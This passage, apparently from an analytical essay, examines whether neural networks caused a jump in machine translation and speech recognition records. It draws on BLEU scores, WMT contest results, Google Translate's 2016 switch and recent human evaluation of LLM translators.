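| Jean and colleagues | 2014 | 8 | 37.2 |
| Luong and colleagues | 2014 | 8 | 37.5 |
| Deep-Att | 2016 | 1 | 39.2 |
| Google | 2016 | 8 | 41.2 |

Neural translation first beat the old record by only half a point, or by 0.8 with WMT's own scoring method. (Comparing the neural 37.5 with the 35.8 on WMT's website gives a lead of 1.7, but that mixes the two scoring methods.) By Graham and colleagues' figures, the winning English-to-French scores had risen by 0.9 points a year between 2007 and 2012, or by 2.2 after correcting for harder test sentences. At those rates, half a point is about three to seven months of progress.

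The later rise is also hard to call a break. The record rose from 37.0 in early 2014 to 41.2 in September 2016, a little under two points a year, which is within the range of yearly gains in the statistical years. That range is wide and comes from different test sentences, so this comparison could miss a moderate speed-up.

Part of Google's gain may not have meant much to readers, either. After ordinary training, its single networks averaged 39.0 BLEU. Google then trained them further to maximise BLEU, which added a point, but *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that human raters saw no matching improvement. Google also used far more hardware, training one basic network for about six days on 96 graphics processors, while Sutskever and colleagues had needed ten days on eight.

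### Neural networks inside phrase-based systems

Researchers were adding neural networks to statistical systems in the same years, which spread the gains out. Sutskever and colleagues used their networks to rescore the thousand best candidates that a phrase-based system produced for each sentence. This raised the score from 33.3 to 36.5, higher than the same networks achieved on their own. A perfect choice among those candidates would have scored about 45, so the phrase-based system produced much better translations than the ones it ranked first.

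The largest gain of this kind came from BBN. *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), by Jacob Devlin and colleagues, described a network that predicts each English word from the English words before it and the nearby words of the Arabic sentence. Adding such networks to BBN's statistical system raised its score on NIST's 2012 Arabic-to-English test by three BLEU points. BBN's Arabic scores had been rising by 1.9 points a year, and two years had passed since the 2012 contest, so even this gain was roughly on trend.

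Systems combining neural and phrase-based translation stayed competitive into 2016. A joint entry from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań and Edinburgh shared first place in Russian-to-English translation that year. Its paper, in ACL's *Proceedings of the First Conference on Machine Translation (WMT)* (2016), describes using neural translation models as extra factors inside a phrase-based system.

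### English to German on the 2013 test

The English-to-German series is better because the scores Sennrich gives for WMT's 2013 test also cover neural systems. The statistical row shows the better of Edinburgh's phrase-based and syntax-based systems.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best statistical system | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
| Neural translation | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
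| Record in this series | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

A University of Montreal system scored 18.9, and Edinburgh's first neural contest entry scored 24.7 a year later. Neural scores rose by 5.8 points, but the record rose by only 2.7 because the Montreal system had scored 3.1 points below the previous record.

Even the 5.8-point rise may be too high. Jean and colleagues at Montreal had already reached 21.1 with an ensemble on the combined 2012 and 2013 test sentences, so the 18.9 could be the score of a single network. The rise from 21.1 would be 3.6 points. On the 2014 test, their ensemble scored 21.6, slightly above the best phrase-based result they knew of, 20.7.

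### How many years early was the 2016 score?

The best earlier score was 22.0 in 2015, and the record had risen by 1.7 points in the two years before that. By AI Impacts' method, the neural system came

$$\frac{24.7 - 22.0}{(22.0 - 20.3)/2} - (2016 - 2015) = 3.2 - 1 = 2.2 \text{ years early}$$

Other choices of trend give other answers:

| Earlier progress used as the yardstick | Points per year | Gain to 24.7 | Gain in years | Years early |
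|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems, 2013–2015 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Best systems, 2007–2014, on the 2007 test | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Phrase-based systems only, 2013–2015 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Phrase-based systems only, 2013–2014 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Only the third row passes the ten-year threshold, mainly because the phrase-based scores rose only from 20.3 to 20.8, which inflates the answer just as the stalled Switchboard record did. The result also depends heavily on which phrase-based score is used. Edinburgh's fell from 20.9 in 2014 to 20.8 in 2015, and under AI Impacts' method 20.9 would remain the best value so far. Using 20.9, as in the last row, cuts the answer from 14.6 years to 4.3.

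The first row is the most defensible because it uses the best scores by any method. The phrase-based rows leave out better systems that existed at the time, so they show how much better neural translation was than one older method.

The 22.0 came from the syntax-based system that Williams and colleagues built, which would have scored about 20.6 without its two small neural language models. Someone measuring the effect of neural networks in general, not just neural translation, could fairly exclude those models. The record for 2015 would then be the phrase-based score of 20.9 from 2014, and the answer would be 4.3 years.

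The 2016 test sentences give a similar result. Edinburgh's 2015 syntax-based system scored 29.3 on them and its neural system scored 34.2, a gain of 4.9 points. Scores on those sentences are about a third higher, so the earlier pace of 0.85 points a year is equivalent to roughly 1.1 points a year on them. By that measure, the neural system arrived about three years early. Some of the gain may be due to training text that the 2015 system didn't have.

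The trend may have steepened, but the evidence is weak. The record rose two points a year from 2015 to 2017, more than twice the pace of 2013–2015. But most of that rise came in a single year, and the next year's gain was 1.3 points. If the record had risen from its 2013 level of 20.3 at the 2007–2014 pace, it would have reached 25.4 in 2017, not far below the actual 26.0.

### Why neural scores rose so fast in a year

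Edinburgh's neural system had the same basic design as Montreal's. It improved mainly by splitting rare words into pieces, adding training text that was only in the target language, and averaging several networks.

The pieces, or subword units, solve the vocabulary problem without placeholders. A program starts with single letters, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the training text, and merges it into a new unit. It repeats this until the list of units reaches a chosen size. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, they become "th", and "th" and "e" may later become "the". Frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces, so the network can write any word. In an example from Sennrich, "temperature" becomes "t-em-per-at-ure" with a list of 1,300 units and "temper-ature" with 10,300, and stays whole with 50,300.

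Splitting words into pieces raised the English-to-German score by 0.8 points, from 22.0 to 22.8, and the English-to-Russian score by 1.3 points. Google used a similar technique, and its single English-to-German network scored 24.6 with word pieces and 23.1 with whole words.

BLEU probably understates the benefit, because rare words make up little of a text but often carry its meaning. For the sentence "The indoor temperature is very pleasant", Bahdanau and colleagues' design produced a placeholder for the subject, Jean and colleagues' design produced "Innenpool" (indoor pool), and the design with subword units produced the correct "Innentemperatur". Koehn and Knowles later compared a neural and a phrase-based system with the same BLEU score of 34.5. The neural system correctly translated 60% of the words that had never occurred in training, compared with 53% for the phrase-based system, so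 neural translation was now slightly better at a task it had at first done poorly.

The other technique, back-translation, let neural systems use text that existed only in the target language, as statistical systems already could. To train an English-to-German system, Edinburgh built one that translates from German to English, ran it on a large amount of German news, and added the resulting pairs to the training text. The English half of each pair contains machine errors, but people wrote the German half, which is the side the system learns to produce.

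In Sennrich's English-to-German comparison, back-translation put a neural ensemble ahead of a syntax-based system. The ensemble scored 23.6 without back-translation and 26.5 with it, while the syntax-based system scored 24.4. Much of the sudden improvement therefore came from giving neural translation a kind of training text its rivals already had.

In 2016, Edinburgh built ensembles from four versions of the same network saved during one training run, which took less computation than earlier methods. Averaging these versions raised the score by 1.5 points from English to German and by 1.1 on average across eight translation directions. Even a single network scored 31.6 on the 2016 English-to-German test, one point above Edinburgh's syntax-based system.

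The three gains from English to German (0.8, 2.9 and 1.5) add up to 5.2 points, close to the 5.8 to be explained. The sum is only a rough guide because the gains come from different tests and experiments. Subword units and back-translation also stayed in use after the networks they were invented for were replaced. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) lists both among the ideas from translation research used in large language models.

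### The 2016 contest by language

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers from 33 groups supplied the human rankings that decide WMT's official results. The organisers split the rankings into about 569,000 pairwise comparisons of systems, computed a score for each system, and declared a tie wherever the likely ranges of the scores overlapped.

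In 2015, Montreal's neural system finished only in the third group in both directions between Czech and English, according to Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) in *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*. A year later, Edinburgh entered its neural system in eight translation directions. It won four outright, tied for first in three and tied for second in one, according to WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016).

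| Direction | Edinburgh's neural system, human ranking | Its BLEU score | Highest BLEU score among its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | First | 34.2 | 32.3 (MetaMind, neural) |
| German to English | First | 38.6 | 35.1 (Edinburgh, phrase-based) |
| English to Czech | First | 25.8 | 23.6 (a neural and a phrase-based system) |
| Czech to English | First | 31.4 | 30.4 (Johns Hopkins, phrase-based) |
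| English to Romanian | Tied for first | 28.1 | 28.9 (a combination of systems) |
| Romanian to English | Tied for first | 33.9 | 39.2 (a commercial online service) |
| Russian to English | Tied for first, with four others | 28.0 | 29.1 (two systems) |
| English to Russian | Tied for second | 26.0 | 26.2 (a commercial online service) |

The other four directions were Finnish and Turkish, each to and from English. From English to Finnish, a neural system from the Abu-MaTran project was one of five entries that tied for first. Statistical systems shared first place from Finnish to English, and commercial online services, which were also statistical at the time, led in both Turkish directions. Neural systems therefore won or shared first place in eight of twelve directions, and their lead was clearest for German and Czech.

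Human rankings and BLEU sometimes disagreed, and not always in the same direction. From Romanian to English, Edinburgh's phrase-based system had a higher BLEU score than its neural one, 35.2 against 33.9, but the judges preferred the neural system. From English to Russian, the judges ranked a system based on hand-written rules first by a wide margin, though its BLEU score was only 22.3. Bojar and colleagues concluded that automatic scores can't fairly compare systems of different kinds. The two-year estimate from BLEU could therefore be too low or too high, and rankings from a single year can't replace it.

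In 2016, WMT tried Graham and colleagues' method of rating translations on a 100-point scale, which provides a little more evidence. Sennrich uses these ratings to compare Edinburgh's neural system with one of the commercial services in translation into English from four languages. The neural system averaged 75.6 for fluency and the service 66.9, a lead of 8.7 points. The lead in adequacy was only one point, and the service scored higher on that measure from Romanian and Russian.

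Graham and colleagues had estimated gains of about two points a year on both scales between 2007 and 2012, which is probably too high. At that pace, neural translation was four years ahead of the service in fluency and half a year ahead in adequacy. This suggests that the most noticeable change was in how natural the translations sounded, although it isn't a jump in the record.

Neural translation between English and German was already ahead on some material in a different contest in 2015, so its lead in 2016 was not sudden. Sennrich reports an analysis in which human editors, leaving aside changes in word order, corrected 28.3% of the words from a phrase-based system and 21.7% from a neural one. Word-order corrections were 3.5% for the phrase-based system and 1.5% for the neural one.

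### How much training text a neural system needs

How soon neural translation overtook the older methods also depended on how much translated text a language had. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems on samples of 0.4 million to 386 million words.

| Training text | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with a large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million words | 1.6 | 16.4 | – |
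| 24 million words | 25.7 | 24.7 | – |
| 386 million words | 31.1 | 28.4 | 30.4 |

With the smallest sample, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the English. It overtook the simple phrase-based system at about 15 million words. On average, each doubling of the training text added about 1.2 points to the phrase-based score and about 3 to the neural one, though the neural gains were much smaller with the largest samples.

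When trained on all the text, the neural system scored 2.7 points higher than the simple phrase-based system, but only 0.7 points higher than the phrase-based system with a language model built from another two billion words of Spanish. Back-translation would presumably have widened that lead.

The 2016 contest roughly fits this pattern. WMT supplied more than 100 million words of German with English translations, but its Romanian collection from the European Parliament had only 11 million. Neural systems won clearly in German but only tied in Romanian. Languages differ in other ways too, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

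Neural systems also translated unfamiliar kinds of text worse than phrase-based systems did. When Koehn and Knowles trained systems on German medical documents and tested them on legal ones, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system 10.2. A neural system trained on translations of the Koran turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based systems tended to leave words untranslated, so readers could at least see that something had gone wrong. A user with little or unusual text could still have been right to prefer the older method in 2017.

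### Another step, or a broken ceiling?

Philipp Koehn, who had helped develop phrase-based translation, didn't regard the results as a break. After the 2016 contest, he put the gain over phrase-based systems at up to three BLEU points in *The State of Neural Machine Translation (NMT)*. He called this significant, but pointed out that statistical systems had also improved greatly over the previous decade and described neural translation as "another step up the ladder". Koehn was writing for Omniscien, a translation company that had built statistical systems, so he had some reason to caution customers against the new method. His estimate of the gain nevertheless agrees with the record. From English to German, a three-point gain would have taken two to four years at the earlier pace.

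Sennrich, who helped build Edinburgh's neural system, gave a talk in 2018 subtitled "Breaking through the Performance Ceiling". It includes a newer version of his 2016 chart of scores on the 2013 test. The 2016 chart had a line for syntax-based systems, which reached 22.0 in 2015. The 2018 chart shows only phrase-based and neural systems, so the best score before 2016 appears stuck at about 21. Measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the jump to neural systems can come out as almost fifteen years on the newer chart, compared with about two on the older one.

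## Google Translate's switch in 2016

Most people first used neural translation through Google Translate. On 27 September 2016, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced that Google's apps now used a neural system for all Chinese-to-English translation, about 18 million translations a day. In mid-November Google extended the system to translation between English and eight languages. *Google Translate Taps Into Neural Machine Translation* (Zeman, 2016) lists them as French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. These languages accounted for over 35% of all translations on the service, according to Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016).

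The change was sudden for users, but it is less clear whether machine translation itself improved suddenly, because the best BLEU scores had risen in several smaller steps.

### Reception in Japan

Japanese users noticed the improvement before Google's November announcement. According to the New York Times magazine article *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), Jun Rekimoto, a professor at the University of Tokyo, saw people discussing it online and began testing Google Translate. He translated lines from *The Great Gatsby* into Japanese and compared them with the novelist Haruki Murakami's published version. He found Google's translation "more transparent" than Murakami's, which had a distinctive style, but noted some "small unnaturalness" in Google's.

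Rekimoto also translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese, used Google Translate to turn it back into English, and asked readers which version was Hemingway's. The main giveaway in Google's version was a missing "the" before "leopard". The demonstration was vivid, but it was a weak test because it used a few sentences from a famous English text that could have been in the system's training data.

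### The system and its public scores

Google's network followed the design Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced two years earlier, but it was much deeper, with eight layers each in the encoder and decoder. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports that simple stacks of layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so the engineers added each layer's input to its output, which made deep networks easier to train.

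They also changed how the program chose between candidate translations. A longer sentence has a lower probability, because every extra word multiplies the total by a number below one, so a plain search favours translations that are too short. For a source sentence *X* and a candidate *Y* with |*Y*| words, Google used the score

$$s(Y,X) = \frac{\log P(Y|X)}{lp(Y)} + cp(X;Y), \qquad lp(Y) = \left(\frac{5+|Y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha}$$

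where *cp* penalises candidates that leave parts of the source untranslated. With α at 0.2, a 10-word candidate with a log probability of −8.0 gets −8.0/1.20 = −6.7 before that penalty. A 20-word candidate with −8.6 gets −8.6/1.33 = −6.5 and wins, although it is less probable. Together the two adjustments raised the score on a set of English-to-French development sentences from 30.3 to 31.4.

Google scored 41.2 BLEU on the public English-to-French test, narrowly setting a record. Deep-Att, the other strong neural system of 2016, had reached 40.4 by combining eight networks. Google's own eight networks also scored 40.4 before extra training to raise BLEU directly. On the 2014 English-to-German test, Google reached 26.3, well above the 20.7 it listed for a phrase-based system. Google did not include Edinburgh's neural system, which had won the 2016 contest, in its comparison. Google was therefore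 far ahead of the phrase-based systems, but other researchers had already achieved much of that improvement.

### How Google calculated "60% fewer errors"

The best-known figure from the release is that the neural system cut translation errors by about 60%. Google based this figure on quality ratings rather than a count of errors. It took 500 sentences per language direction from Wikipedia and news websites, and had each one translated by the old phrase-based service, the neural system and a human translator. People fluent in both languages then rated the three translations side by side, on a scale from 0 for nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation.

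Google's percentages match the share of the gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{\text{neural} - \text{old}}{\text{human} - \text{old}}$$

For Chinese to English, the calculation is (4.263 − 3.694)/(4.636 − 3.694) = 0.569/0.942 = 60%. The table shows the result for every direction, along with a stricter version that replaces the human score with a perfect 6.

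| Direction | Old system | Neural system | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 88% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 59% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
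| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Measured against a perfect score of 6, the average error reduction is about 32%, roughly half the advertised figure. Google's choice to measure against human translations instead is defensible, because raters gave those only about 5, so a 6 may be out of reach. But it means that the human translators' mistakes don't count as errors.

It also makes the percentage very sensitive to those translators' scores. From French to English, the human translations scored only 0.358 points more than the old system. If raters had scored the human translations 0.1 points higher, the reduction would have been 65% instead of 83%. If raters had scored them 0.1 points lower, the reduction would have been 115%, because the network would have outscored the human translators.

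The percentage also does not measure the final quality of the translations. After the switch, Chinese-to-English translations scored 4.26, still well below the old system's 4.87 for Spanish to English. Google's researchers cautioned that the sentences were short and simple, that raters did not always fully understand them, and that the human translators varied in skill.

Google's neural system also outscored a stronger public system. Google downloaded the translations of the best phrase-based system on the 2014 English-to-French test and had people rate 500 of them alongside its own. The phrase-based system averaged 3.87, Google's ensemble of neural networks 4.46 and the human translations 4.82, so the ensemble closed 62% of the gap between the phrase-based system and the human translations.

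An independent team that did count errors found a similar reduction. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017), two annotators marked every error in English-to-Croatian translations, and the neural system made 54% fewer than a plain phrase-based one. Cutting errors by half or more relative to a phrase-based system therefore seems realistic, at least for some languages. But these comparisons between two systems don't show how fast translation had been improving before.

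### Two years of research in one release

The English-to-French record rose in several steps between 2014 and 2016, but people who used a phrase-based service until the autumn of 2016 saw none of the intermediate gains. Google's researchers had built one of the neural systems of 2014, but Le and Schuster explain that neural translation was not yet fast or accurate enough for the public service.

Speed was a serious problem for neural translation. *The AMU-UEDIN Submission to the WMT16 News Translation Task* (2016) reports that in early 2016 the hybrid of neural and phrase-based translation from Poznań and Edinburgh was ten times slower than a purely phrase-based system, even with three graphics processors. Google addressed this by using less precise arithmetic and its own chips. Translating 6,003 sentences took 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors and 384 seconds on one of Google's chips,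 with no loss in BLEU. Outside Google, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang concluded in October, in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016), that neural systems could already run fast enough for commercial use.

A company has little reason to replace a mature product with a new method that is only slightly better and far more expensive to run. It waits until the new method is clearly better, and then its customers get all the accumulated progress at once. The improvement would look large even if research had advanced steadily.

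Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a post quoted by 9to5Google that Translate was improving "more in a single leap" than in the previous ten years combined. According to internal figures reported by The New York Times, the neural system beat the old one by seven BLEU points from English to French, while the old one had gained less than half that in four years. Raters also scored the new translations about 0.4 points higher on the 0-to-6 scale, roughly as much as the old system had gained in its entire history.

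If the old system had gained less than 3.5 points in four years, it had improved by less than 0.9 points a year, so by a rough estimate seven points equaled at least eight years of progress. Pichai's comparison implies at least ten. Subtracting the time since the last update leaves a jump for the public service that was probably close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and may have passed it.

Google's switch is the strongest evidence for a jump in translation, but it concerns one company's product. Google didn't publish its earlier scores, so outsiders can't check how fast Translate had been improving. AI Impacts' method also compares a new result with the best anyone had achieved before, and research systems had already made part of the gain. Google's training collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the public ones, and neural systems benefit more from extra text than phrase-based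 systems do, so the gap between old and new systems may have been wider at Google than in the contests.

Eric Lehman, a Google employee, later remarked that the change had wiped out past advantages in translation. His claim is about competition, since Google's years of work on phrase tables and reordering rules stopped protecting it once a rival could train a network instead. A new method can have that effect even if its performance is exactly on trend.

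### Did BLEU miss a break?

The estimate that neural translation from English to German came about two years early relies on BLEU, and the true figure is higher if BLEU recorded only part of the improvement. At the earlier pace of 0.85 points a year, a system arriving a year after the last record would have needed a gain of 11 × 0.85 = 9.4 points to be ten years early. The measured gain was 2.7 points, so BLEU would have had to miss about 70% of the improvement for neural translation to have come ten years early.

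It can certainly go badly wrong on a single sentence. Take the earlier reference, "the committee will vote on the new budget on friday". The clumsy "the committee will vote on the budget the friday" scored 56.5. A fluent alternative, "on friday the committee will decide on the new budget", matches 9 of 10 single words, 6 of 9 pairs, 3 of 8 triples and 1 of 7 four-word sequences. Its score is

$$100 \times \left(\tfrac{9}{10} \times \tfrac{6}{9} \times \tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{7}\right)^{1/4} = 42.3$$

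Most readers would prefer the second translation, but it scores 14 points lower because it uses a different verb and moves "on friday" to the front. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes much of this noise, but not the bias against systems that regularly rephrase.

Neural systems did produce a different kind of translation. In 2017, Antonio Toral and Víctor Sánchez-Cartagena compared neural and phrase-based systems in nine language directions. The neural output was more fluent and had more accurate word order, but it was worse on very long sentences. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) also summarises these findings. BLEU measures long-distance word order poorly because it compares sequences of at most four words.

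In a study from the same year with the translation company KantanMT, Dimitar Shterionov and colleagues argued that BLEU and similar scores underrate neural output. They trained both kinds of system on the same text and limited the neural ones to four days of training, but the neural systems were still clearly better.

But the change did show up in BLEU scores. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues compared neural and phrase-based systems on United Nations documents in 30 translation directions. The neural systems matched or beat the phrase-based ones in BLEU in almost all of them, and led by seven to nine points when one of the languages was Chinese. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) also notes that neural systems had gained in both BLEU and human rankings.

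BLEU scores have also overstated the quality of neural systems. In the 2016 contest, Edinburgh's neural system had a higher BLEU score for English to Russian than the hybrid from Poznań and Edinburgh, but the human judges ranked the two equal. Likewise, Google's extra training to raise BLEU didn't improve human ratings of its translations, which went from 4.46 to 4.44.

Human ratings are a better guide to the size of the gain, but estimates of how many years of progress it represents range from three to about ten. Google's neural system scored an average of 0.44 points higher than the old service on the 0-to-6 scale, or about 7% of the scale's range. Graham and colleagues had estimated that contest winners gained about two points a year on a 100-point scale between 2007 and 2012. If the two scales are comparable, which is a big assumption, Google's gain equals three to four years of progress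 at that rate. Google equated a gain of that size with all the progress its old system had made in its history of about ten years.

The evidence from human ratings favours a break most strongly for English to German. Graham and colleagues' raters had seen almost no improvement in five years, even as BLEU rose. If their ratings are right, BLEU exaggerated the earlier progress, and any clear gain in 2016 would be many years ahead of the trend. But counting the years is a poor way to measure a gain when the earlier pace was close to zero, as with the stalled Switchboard record.

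BLEU probably understated the neural gain, especially in fluency, but it is much less likely to have missed 70% of it. Researchers could test this better by rating the saved translations of past contest winners side by side, year by year, as Google did with the 2014 winner's translations.

### How researchers score translation now

The WMT contest has since stopped relying on BLEU. In 2025, professional annotators marked each faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error and then gave the passage an overall score, a method called error span annotation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest used this method for most languages and a more detailed error classification for two language pairs. The organizers chose difficult texts because current systems do so well on easy ones.

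Large language models now lead in machine translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in 2025, winning in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

Automatic scores were still misleading that year, even though newer ones use neural networks trained to imitate human ratings. Automatic scoring ranked one entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that automatic scoring was biased towards systems that produce many candidate translations and use an automatic score to choose among them.

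For 2026 the organisers dropped the automatic preliminary ranking and planned to have people judge every system except a few broken ones, according to WMT (2026). Annotators now compare several translations of the same text at once, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. Many language pairs no longer have a human reference translation, so BLEU can't be computed for them in the usual way.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the 2026 human scores for 16 of the 23 language pairs. Human translation from scratch had the highest average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the University of Amsterdam's entry, which also uses language models, were among the six strongest systems. The exact order means little, partly because human translations existed for only six of the 16 pairs. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when the researchers averaged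 over passages and second when they averaged over documents.

The best translation can also depend on whether evaluators measure accuracy or overall quality. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine translation now beats human reference translations on accuracy, but that the ranking of systems changes with the evaluation method.

The newer automatic scores have failings that BLEU never had. Kanojia and colleagues used them to pick the best of many machine translations for each document. Until they added a check on the language, the scores sometimes ranked fluent Russian above a correct translation into Kazakh. BLEU would have given the Russian a low score, since hardly any of its words would match a Kazakh reference. One widely used newer score, MetricX, also rated Google's small TranslateGemma model above Gemini and GPT-5.5, but people gave the TranslateGemma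 translations picked with the automatic scores an average of 54, against 81 for Gemini's and 79 for GPT-5.5's.

Automatic scoring can still differ sharply from human opinion. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic scorer placed translations people wrote from scratch in the middle of the 2026 table, while human judges' scores placed them at the top.

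## The cases compared

Deep learning made several records improve faster, but it rarely caused a jump. The table lists each case, with ImageNet for comparison. "Early" and "late" are measured against the previous trend, using AI Impacts' method. Percentages are relative reductions in error, and points are BLEU points.

| Test | Earlier pace | Jump in the record | Pace afterwards | Gap over a matched baseline | Earlier data |
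|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | About 6% a year (2000–2004) | Almost 9 years late (2011) | 19–20% a year (2013–2017), then 4% | 20–32% | Fair until 2004, then almost none |
| TIMIT | 1.7% a year (1994–1998) | 7.5 years late (2009), then 2 to 20 years early (2010) | 4.6% a year (2009–2012) | About 8% | Few results on a neglected test |
| Broadcast news | – | No record | – | 3–17% | Public, but on other recordings |
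| Voice search, voice input, YouTube | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9–23% | One older score per task |
| English to French | 0.9–2.2 points a year (2007–2012) | About on trend (2014) | Just under 2 points a year (2014–2016) | No close match | New sentences every year |
| English to German | 0.85 points a year (2013–2015) | About 2 years early (2016) | 2 points a year (2015–2017) | 2–4 points | Three years of scores from one lab |
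| Google Translate | Under 0.9 points a year | Probably close to 10 years early (2016) | Unknown | About 7 points, loosely matched | Unpublished |
| ImageNet | 9% in one year | 3–6 years early (2012) | 40% a year (2012–2015) | 37% | Two earlier winners |

### Narrow wins, then faster gains

The first neural systems to set public records in speech and translation did so by small margins. The margin was 0.3 points on Switchboard, 1.4 on TIMIT and half a BLEU point from English to French. That is what we should expect when researchers publish a new method while it is still worse than the old one. If *O(t)* is the older method's best score at time *t* and *N(t)* is the new method's, then on a test where higher is better the record is

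$$R(t) = \max\big(O(t),\, N(t)\big)$$

The new method starts out worse than the old one but improves faster, so the record begins to improve faster when the new method overtakes the old. The record jumps only if the new method improves a lot between one published result and the next. English-to-German translation came closest to a jump. Neural scores rose by 5.8 points in a year, but the first 3.1 points only closed the gap with the older method.

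Google Translate looks different because its users never saw the new method while it was worse than the old one. They went from *O(t)* to *N(t)* some time after *N(t)* had passed *O(t)*.

The switches to deep learning in speech and translation also differed in how much of the old system engineers replaced. Speech researchers kept the dictionary, the language model and the decoder, so the first hybrid systems benefited from decades of work on those parts. They immediately had a large lead over a matched baseline. Neural language models were added to the record-setting systems later, which spread the effect of deep learning over several years.

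Translation researchers replaced the whole system at once, and the early neural versions lost the ability to handle rare words and to learn from text in the target language alone. Much of the English-to-German gain in 2016 came from restoring those abilities with subword units and back-translation.

The gap between the old and new methods was larger in speech, measured in years of earlier progress. On Switchboard, it equaled about four to six years at the 2000–2004 pace. In English-to-German translation, the neural system of 2016 scored 2.6 points higher than the best statistical system that year, or about three years of progress at the earlier pace. Yet the record improved more in translation when the new method arrived. In speech, Microsoft's fairly simple network far outperformed a simple Gaussian-mixture system but only matched the elaborate systems of 2002 to 2004.

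Speech also followed a stall, which makes the later gains harder to interpret. If the Switchboard record had kept improving at the 2000–2004 pace, it would have reached about 8.9% in 2013. The actual record was 12.6%, which put it

$$\frac{\ln(12.6/8.9)}{0.0597} \approx 6 \text{ years behind}$$

By 2017 the speech recognition record was four or five years ahead of the old trend. It had gained about ten years on that trend in only four, but more than half of the gain made up for the earlier stall. Translation had no comparable stall. Phrase-based systems improved slowly in their last years, but syntax-based systems were still improving.

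### Was Constantin right about speech?

In the 2017 review, Constantin dated the break in speech recognition to 2011, when hybrid neural systems arrived. That date is right if a break means a large gap over a matched baseline, but not if it means a jump in the record. Constantin also thought that accuracy on conversational speech had been levelling off before 2011, and so treated that slowdown as the trend.

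Constantin doubted whether neural networks had improved BLEU scores in translation at all. Constantin had Google's scores from 2016 but no earlier scores on the same tests, and compared two OpenMT contests that used different sentences. Better evidence already existed from the 2016 WMT contest, where Edinburgh's neural system beat its syntax-based one by 3.6 points on the same English-to-German sentences. The improvement was real, but Constantin's caution about whether it broke the trend still seems reasonable.

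Constantin also guessed that the fields differed because deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than words and other symbols, since some networks resemble the parts of the brain that process the senses. The Switchboard results don't fit this well. Microsoft's better language models, which deal only with words, cut errors by 23% in 2016, while its choice of network for scoring sounds cut them by 14% to 19%. Large language models now lead in translation too.

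### The case for steady progress

The best evidence for steady progress is NIST's 2004 telephone test. IBM's error rate on it fell by an average of 6.1% a year between 2004 and 2021, almost exactly as fast as the records had improved in the early 2000s. In translation, the English-to-French record rose after 2014 at a rate within the range of earlier rates, and Koehn saw neural translation as one more step in a long series.

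Deep learning may still have made a substantial difference, even though the long-run average was steady. Without it, progress in speech might have stayed slow, because the Gaussian-mixture labs had already used most of the Fisher calls and their adaptation and training methods were mature. The 17-year average also includes four years in which the Switchboard error rate fell more than three times as fast as before. Those four years would have mattered much more than the average to someone planning a product in 2013.

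The view that progress was steady fits machine translation better than speech recognition, because the translation record always stayed within a few years of most plausible trends. But it is less well supported for translation in one respect, because the earlier trend is based on a few scores and a correction that uses an unnamed system.

### Did the scores miss a leap in usefulness?

Some people accept that the scores improved fairly smoothly but still think the systems changed abruptly. A recogniser that gets one word in five wrong is nearly useless for dictation, while one that gets one in twenty wrong can save time. Steady progress in word error rate could therefore suddenly change what people can do with a recogniser.

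For a rough idea of how sudden the change is, consider a simple model in which each word in a ten-word sentence has the same independent chance *e* of an error. The share of sentences without a mistake is then (1 − *e*)<sup>10</sup>.

| Word error rate | Ten-word sentences without an error |
|---|---|
| 19.3% (2000) | 12% |
| 15.2% (2004) | 19% |
| 8.0% (2015) | 43% |
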